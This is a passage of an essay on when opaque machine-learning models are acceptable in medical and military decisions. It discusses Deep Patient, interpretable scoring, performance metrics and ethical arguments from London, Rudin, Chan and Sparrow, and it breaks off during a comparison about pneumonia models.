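# Black-Box and Interpretable Models in Medical and Military Decisions: When Opacity Is Acceptable

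## What a black box is and how the question arose

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it turns input into output, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Some of the most accurate prediction systems are black boxes, and both hospitals and armed forces have taken an interest in them. In April 2017, Tommi Jaakkola, an MIT professor who works on applications of machine learning, told the journalist Will Knight that "you don't want to just rely on a 'black box' method", whether the decision is about an investment, a patient or perhaps a military matter (Knight, 2017, *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, MIT Technology Review).

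Knight's main medical example was Deep Patient, a program that a research group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built from the records of about 700,000 people. It estimated which patients would develop which diseases. Joel Dudley, who led the group, said many methods were fairly good at this but Deep Patient was much better. It also seemed able to predict schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to do, and Dudley could not say how. "We can build these models," he told Knight, "but we don't know how they work."

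The military had a similar worry. The United States was putting billions of dollars into machine learning to pilot vehicles, identify targets and sift intelligence data, and the Department of Defense had named the lack of explainability as a key obstacle. David Gunning, who ran a new programme on the problem at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Knight that such systems often produce many false alarms, so an analyst needs extra help to understand why a system made a recommendation.

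Jaakkola attributed the difficulty to size. A deep neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes a new number to the layer above. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's final output is close to the right answers. Jaakkola thought a person might understand a very small network, but he said that with thousands of units per layer and perhaps hundreds of layers, it becomes "quite un-understandable".

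The word "just" in Jaakkola's remark matters because he objected to relying on a black box alone and did not propose a ban. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers are working to create neural networks* also quotes him crediting deep learning with "big advances" in computer vision and language processing. He left open what should accompany the black box. It could be an explanation, a second opinion from a person, or a long record of good test results, and each would require something quite different of a hospital or an army.

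### The text-selection method of 2016

Jaakkola's own work suggests that he had some form of explanation in mind. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided a text-reading model into two networks. One of them, the selector (their word was "generator"), reads the whole document and gives each word a probability of selection. The other, the predictor (their "encoder"), receives only the selected words and has to make its prediction from those. The researchers trained the two together to keep one quantity as small as possible:

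cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The error term pushes the selector towards words that are enough to get the right answer. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term pushes it towards whole phrases rather than scattered words. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ by hand, but they never gave the networks examples of passages a person would have picked.

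They tested the method on beer reviews. Users of a website had written about 1.5 million reviews and rated each beer for qualities such as appearance, smell and palate. For about a thousand of the reviews, human annotators had also marked which sentences dealt with which quality. The selector picked 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Of the words it picked for appearance, 96% were in sentences the annotators had marked for that quality. The corresponding figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A rival method, which ranked words by the weight a single network gave them, reached 81%, 88% and 65%. Predictions from the short selections were nearly as accurate as predictions from the full text.

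According to MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves*, the group next applied the method, in unpublished work, to thousands of pathology reports on breast biopsies. It had also begun to use the method on mammograms, selecting regions of the image instead of words. Regina Barzilay, who had had breast cancer herself, was also working with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a system that searches pathology reports for patients whom researchers might want to study. By the time of *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), pairing a selector with a predictor had become the typical framework in that paper's field.

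Suppose such a system marks a pathology report as showing cancer and highlights one phrase. The doctor then knows that the predictor received only that phrase as input. If the phrase is about the patient's mother, the doctor can reject the prediction.

The doctor still cannot see why the selector, which read everything, chose that phrase, or how the predictor got from the phrase to its answer. Lei and colleagues concede that a complex encoder "reveals little about its internal workings", and their method does not change the encoder. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the same point about images in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper shows which regions of a husky picture count towards the label "Siberian husky" and which count towards "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, so knowing which parts of an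 image a network uses does not tell us how it uses them.

The beer result shows that the selected words were on the right topic, but not that the model used them sensibly. The researchers had also made the task easier. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its look as well, and this correlation could have confused the model, so for each quality the researchers trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings diverged. Hospital records may not allow this kind of selection.

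### Opaque to whom, and why

A system is opaque to a person when it is a black box to them, so the same system can be opaque to a nurse and clear to the engineer who built it. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

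Secrecy can make a simple model opaque. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its maker treats the formula as a trade secret. Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, people could follow the model if they were allowed to see it. With a published deep network, by contrast, anyone can inspect every weight and still not learn why it gave a particular answer.

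A complex model is not always opaque. Rudin describes a lending model made of hundreds of separate conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The full model might fill several pages, but the bank can give each rejected applicant a complete reason in one line by naming a condition the applicant met.

The developer often understands a system better than the user does, but not always. Knight's article opens with an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia, whose network had learned to drive by watching a person. Even the engineers who designed it might have struggled to identify the reason for any single action. Dudley was in the same position with Deep Patient. In a military setting, the gap between developer and user can also be deliberate, for example when an operator lacks clearance for details that the manufacturer and an official auditor both have.

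These differences affect the remedy. Disclosure to an auditor addresses secrecy, and teaching helps a user who lacks the background. Neither does much to make a network with millions of weights understandable. The options for such a network are to build a different kind of model, add an explanation, or rely on tests.

An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow the actual calculation behind each output. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models. A post hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and uses a second method to explain the output afterwards. Knight describes one from the University of Washington that could highlight the keywords in a message that a classifier had attributed to a terrorist. Such an explanation approximates the model and may be wrong about it. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the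 model, and nobody would need the original. The 2016 method falls somewhere between an interpretable model and a post hoc explanation, because the selection is a real step in the calculation but the steps before and after it are opaque.

### One patient, two models

Doctors have used points-based scores for decades. Rudin gives a five-line example that estimates the risk of a new arrest, with both the items and the points chosen by an algorithm. The score below has the same form, but its items, numbers and patient are invented. It estimates the chance that a patient leaving hospital will be readmitted within a month. The patient is a 78-year-old woman who takes twelve medicines, was last in hospital four months ago, has healthy kidneys and lives with her daughter.

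| Item | Points | This patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier hospital stay in the past six months | 2 | 2 |
| Poor kidney function | 1 | 0 |
| Ten or more medicines | 1 | 1 |
| Lives with someone who can help | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 3 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 4)) turns the total into a risk. A total of 3 gives 27%, 4 gives 50% and 5 gives 73%. The doctor can check the sum in her head. If she learns that the daughter is moving out next week, she removes the −1 and the risk rises to 50%. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as whether the patient can afford her medicines. The score might still predict poorly, even though everyone understands it.

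Deep Patient (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) would use a quite different method for the same woman and estimate something else, her chance of a new diagnosis in the coming year. Her record becomes a list of 41,072 entries covering her diagnoses, medicines, procedures, laboratory tests and topics drawn from her doctors' notes. The first layer turns the list into 500 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the entries, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1. Two more layers of 500 units repeat the operation. The three layers have about 21 million weights, which the program learned by reconstructing patient records after the researchers had blanked out random entries. The last 500 numbers go to a separate set of 100 decision trees for each of 78 diseases, and each set produces an estimate, such as 0.64 for heart failure.

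Her doctor could print all 21 million weights and understand the prediction no better. None of the 500 numbers stands for a named trait such as "frail" or "short of breath", so the doctor has no entry to correct when the daughter moves out. Miotto and colleagues acknowledged that the learned features are "not easily interpretable" and proposed pairing the program with a tool to help clinicians see what drove a prediction. With three layers, Deep Patient was small by later standards. Seven years after Knight's article, the same magazine was still reporting on the puzzle, and *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) described it in language models.

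### How to measure performance

People can count a model's mistakes even when they cannot follow how it works. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease it is meant to detect.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

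Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten of the model's alarms are therefore false, even though its sensitivity and specificity sound good.

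Positive predictive value falls as the disease becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 7%. The same arithmetic applies to an analyst searching surveillance data for a few hostile vehicles among thousands of civilian ones, and it probably explains some of the false alarms Gunning complained about.

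Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides the problem. It is 89.5% in the table, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 95%. Deep Patient is a real example. A later review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, repeated that it predicted disease "with over 90% accuracy", and the original figure was 92.9%. But Miotto and colleagues also reported an average F-score of 0.181 out of 1. The F-score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is low whenever either is low, so for a typical disease the program missed most of the true cases, raised mostly false alarms, or did both.

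The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, against 0.659 for the same kind of decision trees applied directly to the raw records. On schizophrenia, the result that puzzled Dudley, it reached 0.853, but the trees on the raw records reached 0.791, so most of the signal was already in those records. That signal may have come from the doctors' own suspicions. The records included their notes and the number of laboratory tests each patient had undergone, though not the results, and a doctor who suspects an illness writes notes and orders tests accordingly. Nobody has shown that this is the explanation, but the model's opacity makes it hard to rule out.

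A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Scientific American recounts an early example, in which a driving network built by the researcher Dean Pomerleau went wrong at a bridge. Pomerleau tested its responses to many images and found that it had been judging the road's direction from the roadside grass, which the bridge lacked. Rudin cites a medical case in which a network for reading chest X-rays had used the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray machine and not the patient.

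Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was built on, for example because a hospital has a new X-ray machine. The safeguard is validation, which means measuring performance on cases the model was not built from, ideally in the place and for the task where people will use it. The Mount Sinai group tested Deep Patient on 76,214 patients whose records were not used in training, and on diagnoses from a later year, but all within its own hospital system. It had not yet carried out its planned trials on other hospitals' records. A hospital can use validation to estimate fairly well how often a model will fail on patients like those in the test. Nautilus' *Is artificial intelligence permanently inscrutable* claims that no one can predict when neural networks might fail because nobody knows quite how they work, which is therefore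 too strong as a general claim. But validation is much less useful for predicting which patient a model will fail on next, or what will happen when the patients change.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

How much a wrong output matters depends on whether a person decides what to do with it before it takes effect. Most medical tools are decision-support systems, software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides. Barzilay's search of pathology reports is one, and so is a program that picks out patterns in surveillance data for an intelligence analyst. Other systems act on their outputs directly. The network in Nvidia's car took in sensor data and sent commands straight to the steering and brakes. The autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the American military was testing in 2017 are also in this second group.

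A doctor who reads an explanation, such as a highlighted phrase, before treating a patient can still change her decision. Once a vehicle has braked or fired, an explanation helps only investigators and whoever builds the next version. The vehicle's safety therefore has to come from testing beforehand and from limits on where and when people may use it.

The boundary is less firm in practice, however. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. An analyst with four hundred alerts and one hour may approve them all, in which case the system is effectively acting on its own.

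## The ethical arguments for and against requiring interpretable models

In a hospital, Rudin's rule that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models harms patients when the interpretable model is less accurate. The philosopher Alex John London raised this objection in 2019, and much of the later debate in medicine consists of replies to him. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and identified London as the figurehead of one camp. The other camp follows Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to autonomy, justice and the other established principles of medical ethics. The review found no consensus and no shift towards either camp over time.

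### London's argument

London argues that people who demand explanations from medical software wrongly assume that medicine resembles engineering. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because she knows the loads, the materials and the laws that connect them. Doctors, by contrast, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still cannot say for certain why it works. Their judgements about individual patients are often no easier to explain. They adjust for age or other illnesses based on associations absorbed from experience, and an equally qualified colleague might weigh them differently.

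In medicine, tested results have also proved more reliable than plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false. A theory about how drugs act led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with bone marrow transplants and very high doses of chemotherapy, which harmed patients. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate, so the researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London infers that a careful test deserves more confidence than the theory meant to explain its result.

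The remaining premise is that less accurate models harm patients. A less sensitive test misses more people who are ill, and a less specific one sends more healthy people for needless procedures. Suppose 5,000 of the people a hospital network screens have a disease. If a black box would detect 90% of them and an interpretable model 85%, choosing the interpretable model means missing 250 more patients. London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without concrete assurance of some benefit that makes up for such losses.

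His conclusion is narrower than that phrase suggests. He objects to a *blanket* preference for simpler models, and would drop his objection if somebody showed that patients gain enough from the simpler model. He also wants hospitals to use each model only for the task on which researchers have tested it, rather than trust any model with a good score.

London also thinks that interpretability can mislead. One model for predicting readmission gave weight to a negative cocaine test in the patient's record. A doctor can see this without knowing what the test result indicates or how it might relate to the causes of readmission. When people can read a model's associations, they are tempted to treat them as causes. London says the same of the much-cited pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. In London's view, its critics wanted an answer that could not be found in the data.

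### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made a similar point on Twitter. He asked readers to imagine they had cancer and had to choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate, and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

A ban would mean ten fewer cures per hundred patients, so most people will hesitate to support one. The example is persuasive partly because Hinton supplies the cure rates, which in practice are the hardest thing to find out. A real patient would want to know who measured the 90% rate, on which patients, and whether she resembles them. Hinton also offers only two surgeons, and the choice is less obvious if there is a third option, such as an interpretable system that cures 89% or a human surgeon who consults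 the black box before operating.

Hinton's example is a good argument against a ban on black boxes, but the ban Rudin proposes has an exception. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes her as accepting a black box for high-stakes decisions if somebody has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. Hinton's AI surgeon could meet that condition. He and Rudin disagree more about how common such systems will be than about whether this one should be allowed.

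### What doctors do with an accurate output

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with unexplained drugs is a powerful objection to rejecting opaque systems entirely, but they dispute the inference from accuracy to benefit. A diagnostic model only produces an output. A doctor must then decide whether to believe it and what to do, and the patient may not follow the advice, so a gain in accuracy can disappear at any of these points. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who holds that even when a system beats experts in validation, its clinical benefit remains "genuinely uncertain".

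One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when following it would give better results. According to research that Hatherley and colleagues cite, this aversion is most common among users who are experts in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or perceive it as opaque. Many doctors meet all three conditions.

In the screening example, this could reverse London's result. The black box correctly flags 4,500 patients and the interpretable model 4,250. Suppose doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct alarms and 90% of the interpretable model's. Then 3,600 patients get treatment with the black box and 3,825 with the interpretable model. If the 90% rate stayed the same, the black box would lead to more patients being treated only if doctors acted on more than 85% of its correct alarms. These figures are invented, and a hospital would have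 to measure how often its doctors act on each model's correct alarms.

Doctors may also want something other than accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI tool to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point to suspicious regions of a slide, which they would then judge for themselves. The latter may care more about seeing why the tool picked a region than about how often it is right. The three philosophers argue that even if a preference for interpretable tools is mere prejudice, developers have reason to respect it, because a tool can't help anyone if doctors refuse to use it.

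That last argument holds only if doctors' attitudes stay the same. Training and a record of good results might change their minds, and a hospital that never tried to do so would keep missing the extra patients. The main argument also has a problem, because the gap between accuracy and benefit exists for interpretable models too. A doctor can trust a readable model too much as easily as she can ignore an opaque one. The gap is therefore a reason to measure patient outcomes when doctors use each kind of model, and London himself asks for such trials.

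The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hatherley and colleagues say that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice, but like London, they object only to a blanket rule, and they expect that opaque systems could bring patients substantial benefits. They disagree with London about what to do before trial results are available. London puts the burden of proof on whoever prefers the less accurate model, while Hatherley and colleagues think superior accuracy alone does not justify that presumption.

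Hatherley and colleagues doubt that post hoc explanations offer both accuracy and understanding, partly because explaining how a system reached its output differs from justifying that output, which requires grounds for thinking it correct. If a program highlights the part of a breast scan that led it to classify a patient as high-risk, a doctor who disagrees still has little reason to change her mind.

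The dispute presupposes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. DARPA asserted one when it announced its explainability programme in 2016, and Rudin denies that it is general. Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true of the best possible models, but a hospital buys a model that a particular team found with limited data and time, and a team that can see its model's mistakes may find a better model. Comparisons on real data are needed to determine how large the loss is in practice, if there is one.

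### What the patient is owed

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to black boxes even if their results are reliable. He argues mainly that doctors must be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations in order to treat patients effectively and respect their dignity and autonomy.

This claim is partly about results. Patients who do not understand a frightening diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and those who do not see why they are taking a drug with harsh side effects may stop taking it. Chan cites evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to their treatment. The claim is also about respect. Patients who have just learned that they have a serious disease often ask how the doctor knows. A doctor who can say only that the computer found it is treating them as less than partners in their own care, even if the computer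 is very good.

Chan takes a further problem from the ethicist Rosalind McDougall, which is that any ranking of treatments depends on a judgement about what matters. A system might favour the longest life even if it means more suffering, and a patient with the opposite priorities would receive advice that is wrong for her. This danger is serious, but removing it may not require an interpretable model, because the developers know what they built the system to maximise and can disclose it even if nobody can interpret its weights.

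Chan would still let doctors use a black box when a patient is in a dire situation, or when the doctor can confirm each suggestion independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. The second exception covers many of the decision-support tools that hospitals might want, as long as doctors have time to check the suggestions.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already deliver diagnoses they cannot explain. An idiopathic illness has no known cause, and doctors reach a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out everything else, yet nobody says these patients cannot consent to treatment. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor who has ruled out five diseases can tell the patient which five and how. The patient then learns how the doctor reached the diagnosis, even though the cause of the illness is unknown.

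Their other reply is that when a model recommends a treatment, the doctor either has other grounds for it, which she can give the patient, or has none, in which case she could not assess the model's explanation anyway. The second claim is too strong, because the doctor in the earlier example, whose system highlighted a phrase about the patient's mother, can see that the system has made a mistake without having an alternative diagnosis.

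According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about a current patient, and that the most compelling reason to want a causal explanation is that it may improve the care of future patients. Chan's patient would object that her question was about why the doctor thinks she is ill, not about the science.

### When treatment is scarce or about to stop

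Most of these arguments concern a single patient whose interests the doctor shares. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, consider cases in which one patient's gain is another's loss, using the allocation of livers for transplant as their example. For two decades most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, and have estimated that risk with MELD, a score based on three measurements from the patient. Britain has introduced a system that uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the person in whom it should last longest. Every variable has a linear relationship with the result, so a doctor can still work out how much each one counted.

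Researchers have also built neural networks that predict death within 90 days of a transplant. Rueda and colleagues report that such models are more accurate than linear ones but do not show how much weight each variable has. Developers can leave out ethnicity or place of residence, but a combination of clinical variables may carry the same information.

Accuracy serves justice in outcomes, measured by how much life each liver yields. Procedural justice concerns how the decision is made, and it requires reasons that people can inspect and challenge. A patient who loses her place on the transplant list may die as a result. Rueda and colleagues think she is entitled to ask why, and that a hospital using an opaque model cannot fully answer her. They call the use of such models problematic but do not rule it out. For instance, accuracy may reasonably come first when there are three livers and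 only three suitable patients, because the model then excludes nobody.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a patient can appeal to the person who makes the final allocation, and that auditors can test a black box for bias. There is evidence that such audits work. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, describe how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found significant bias against Black Americans in a proprietary algorithm that insurers applied to millions of people a year. The researchers worked around its opacity with large, detailed data sets and some ingenuity. An audit of this kind can reveal an unfair pattern across a population, but it cannot show whether that pattern determined the decision to refuse a particular patient. The procedural argument therefore still holds, at least for decisions that deny someone a treatment she needs to live.

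Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, consider decisions to stop treatment because it is unlikely to work or no longer worth pursuing. Families and doctors often disagree about these decisions. Research suggests that a lack of openness about what the doctors expect, and about whether cost is the real reason for stopping, contributes to the disputes. Prince and colleagues do not think opacity is enough to reject a tool, although a black box seems unlikely to resolve disputes about hidden reasons. Doctors' own forecasts near the end of life are often inaccurate, and their stated reasons may be rationalisations after the fact. A better forecast might help a family choose what the patient would have wanted, though Prince and colleagues consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient.

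Prince and colleagues also describe a basic problem for London's argument, which relies on testing to show which model is better. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die whatever doctors do, and it is wrong about 20 of them. The doctors believe the prediction and withdraw treatment from all 100, who die. The hospital's records then show that the model was right every time, so they can't be used to test its accuracy. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking at patients whose treatment continued despite a bad forecast. Using an interpretable model would distort the records in the same way, though doctors could at least see which features led to a prediction of death and question them.

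### Trust based on reliability

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended black boxes on more general grounds in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), with an argument about what justifies a belief. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* describes a doctor who acts on a model that predicts sepsis in intensive care because she believes the model is trustworthy. According to reliabilism, a belief like hers is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics.

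Durán and Jongsma apply this idea to computers under the name computational reliabilism. The evidence for reliability comes from checks that the program does what its developers intended and matches real data, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge used to build it. A doctor with good evidence of this kind may believe the output without following the calculation.

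They also doubt that transparency could justify trust instead. People usually try to explain a black box with a second algorithm, and then they need a reason to trust that one. If the reason is that it is reliable, reliability could equally have justified trust in the original. This is a strong argument against post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a five-line points score, which needs no second algorithm.

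Durán and Jongsma say that doctors must still deliberate about what is desirable rather than simply obey a reliable model. For example, a reliable forecast that a patient has six months to live does not settle whether to operate. On this point, they agree with Chan more than their title suggests.

Doctors can rarely check the evidence for a model themselves, so they depend on the people who built and tested it. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* quotes Starke and colleagues, who call this "indirect trust". It is ordinary in medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs though few have inspected the factories that make them. But how far such trust is justified depends on how candid the developers are, and secrecy undermines it more than complexity does.

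A model's reliability also depends on the conditions in which it is used. Yoon and colleagues use a well-known example of a shortcut, a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Photographs of wolves on grass would expose the shortcut, but a tester has to think of trying them. An explanation that highlights the snow would suggest that test. Some insight into a model is therefore useful before anyone relies on it, even for a reliabilist, because it leads to better tests.

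### Is a model like a drug?

London's argument relies heavily on the example of lithium. A patient might ask how lithium works in the body, or she might ask why her doctor recommends it. Yoon and colleagues point out that shared decisions between doctors and patients usually depend on why the doctor recommends a treatment. Any competent doctor can explain a recommendation of lithium by saying that the patient has unstable moods, that trials in people with the same illness showed a benefit, and that nothing in her record rules the drug out. Chan makes the same reply to London. A doctor who passes on a black box's recommendation may fully understand the drug but not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

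How much this weakens the analogy depends on the model's task. If a model detects eye disease in a photograph, the doctor can reason as she would from a laboratory test, because she knows what share of positive results were correct in similar patients. That is about as good as her reason for prescribing lithium. Blackman and Veerapen report that some defenders of black boxes compare them to MRI scanners, which doctors use without being able to explain how they work. Chan's reply is still strong when a model recommends a treatment that nobody has tried for the patient's illness, because the only evidence for the treatment is then the model's hidden reasoning.

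A trial of lithium also establishes more than the validation of a model does. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison group, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. Validation shows only that a model's outputs were correlated with the right answers in one set of patients, and the correlation may vanish when doctors change how they treat people. In an equivalent trial of a model, researchers would randomly assign patients or hospitals to care with or without it, then count deaths, complications or recoveries. A model with good validation results but no such trial is closer to a promising compound than to lithium, and promising compounds often fail, according to London's own figures.

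A drug also has a stable composition. A lithium tablet contains the same substance this year as last year, and human bodies change slowly. Models vary in how stable they are.

| | What stays the same | What can change | What a good trial would cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium | The substance in every tablet | The patient's other illnesses and medicines | Its effect on people with a stated illness |
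| Model with fixed weights and one task | The calculation, until the developer updates it | Scanners, record-keeping, the mix of patients, treatment habits | That version, in hospitals like those in the trial |
| Model that a hospital retrains on new data | The task | The calculation itself, as well as everything above | Only the version that researchers tested |
| General-purpose language model | Little, from the hospital's side | The version, the wording of the request and the task | The versions and tasks that researchers tested |

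A screening model with fixed weights, a single task and a trial of patient outcomes is the most like a drug, so London's analogy is sound for it. Deep Patient was much less like a drug, because a change in how the hospital kept records would have changed the model's inputs even if its weights stayed the same. A general-purpose language model that answers whatever a doctor types has hardly any of the features that make it reasonable to prescribe lithium without understanding how it works.

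### Does the argument carry over to war?

London's argument can also be made about military targeting. If an opaque system mistakes fewer civilians for fighters than any transparent alternative, an army that insists on transparency will kill more civilians. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on error rates measured under realistic conditions, which are hard to obtain in war. Enemy fighters hide, move and imitate civilians, a problem radiologists don't face when looking for tumours. After a strike, there may be nobody to establish who the dead were. If an army counted everyone it hit as a fighter, its records would make the system look more accurate than it was, as in the case of the hospital that withdrew treatment from all 100 patients.

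Medical and military decisions also put different people at risk. A cancer patient can weigh an opaque AI surgeon's 90% cure rate against a human surgeon's 80% and consent. A civilian near a military target has no such choice, and most of the benefit goes to someone else. Chan's argument about what doctors owe their patients also has no direct military counterpart, since nobody explains a strike to its target beforehand. Instead, commanders demand reasons before the attack, and investigators and bereaved families demand them afterwards.

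Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A system is predictable to the extent that people can anticipate what it will do, and understandable to the extent that they can make sense of why it does it. A system can have one property without much of the other. An image classifier with a long record of steady results in one setting may be predictable there even if no one understands it. Conversely, any soldier can understand how pressure sets off a landmine, but nobody can predict who will step on it.

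Holland Michel also distinguishes technical predictability, which means that a system performs as consistently as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which means that people can foresee its individual actions in a real setting. Even if a drone searching unfamiliar buildings performed exactly as it did in tests, its operators would not know which room it would enter next or whom it would find there. An interpretable model would not remove that uncertainty, because it comes from the building's layout and occupants.

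Understanding a system matters most when conditions differ from those in the tests. In a stable setting, a commander can rely on the system's record, much as Durán and Jongsma's doctor does. When the unit moves from desert to forest, that record is of little use, and the commander has to judge whether the change affects the system. She can do that only if someone knows what the system responds to. Pomerleau could explain why his driving network failed at the bridge only after he learned that it relied on the grass beside the road. Because armies often fight in places where they have not tested their equipment, the case for some understanding is stronger in war than in a hospital that screens the same population every year.

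Another ethical question is who is accountable for a death. Yoon and colleagues describe a medical thought experiment in which a model mistakes a patient's COVID-19 for a common cold, and the doctor sends the patient home. They argue that the doctor bears more of the blame if she could follow the model's faulty reasoning than if she could not, so interpretability is relevant to accountability.

Robert Sparrow, one of the three philosophers who replied to London, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death. He thought no one could be held responsible when a weapon learns and selects its own targets, because the programmer could not foresee the choice, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Andreas Matthias had named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

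Interpretability would narrow the responsibility gap in some cases. An officer who could read why a system marked a truck as hostile, and approved the strike although the reason was absurd, is plainly at fault. But if responsibility depended only on what the officer could read, an opaque system would protect him, and armies would have a motive to buy opaque systems. It seems better to judge the decision to rely on the system. Investigators can ask whether anyone had tested it in similar conditions, what error rate the tests found and whether the commander knew, all without understanding how the model works internally. Sparrow considered a comparison with long-range weapons, whose users accept the risk that some will go astray, and thought it became less fair as weapons became more autonomous. The comparison still looks fair for a classifier with a measured error rate, but it is much weaker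 for a system that searches for targets for hours over unsurveyed ground.

Nathan Wood, in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), doubts that explainability is as important as the International Committee of the Red Cross and the American Department of Defense believe. He argues that many autonomous military systems contain no AI, so the demand for explainability is irrelevant to them, and that most of the rest use fairly simple AI that is easy to explain. For the few opaque systems, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair them. Soldiers instead need training and experience with a system to know when to rely on it. Wood also sees a danger in explanations, because a system that can explain itself may seem more reliable than it is. He cautions against overrating explainable AI but does not oppose its use.

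His argument is strongest for weapons that act within seconds, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where nobody has time to read a reason. It fits intelligence work less well. An analyst who spends two days preparing a list of possible targets is also a user, and her position is much like that of a doctor with a scan. She has time to examine the system's reason for each name, other evidence to compare it with, and a superior who will ask her why the name is there. His claim that most military AI is simple may also become outdated, because it describes the systems of a particular period.

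## Comparisons of interpretable and black-box models on the same data

London's objection to interpretable models holds only where they are less accurate. Researchers can measure the difference by building both kinds of model from the same records and testing them on the same patients. When the records are tables of ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, the loss in accuracy from choosing a good interpretable model has usually been small and sometimes zero. The loss tends to be larger for images. For free text, no interpretable model seems to be nearly as accurate as the best black-box models.

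### The asthma rule

The best-known comparison began in the mid-1990s, when a project at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. On one set of patients, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results. On another set, the networks led by about 0.02. The project team nevertheless chose logistic regression.

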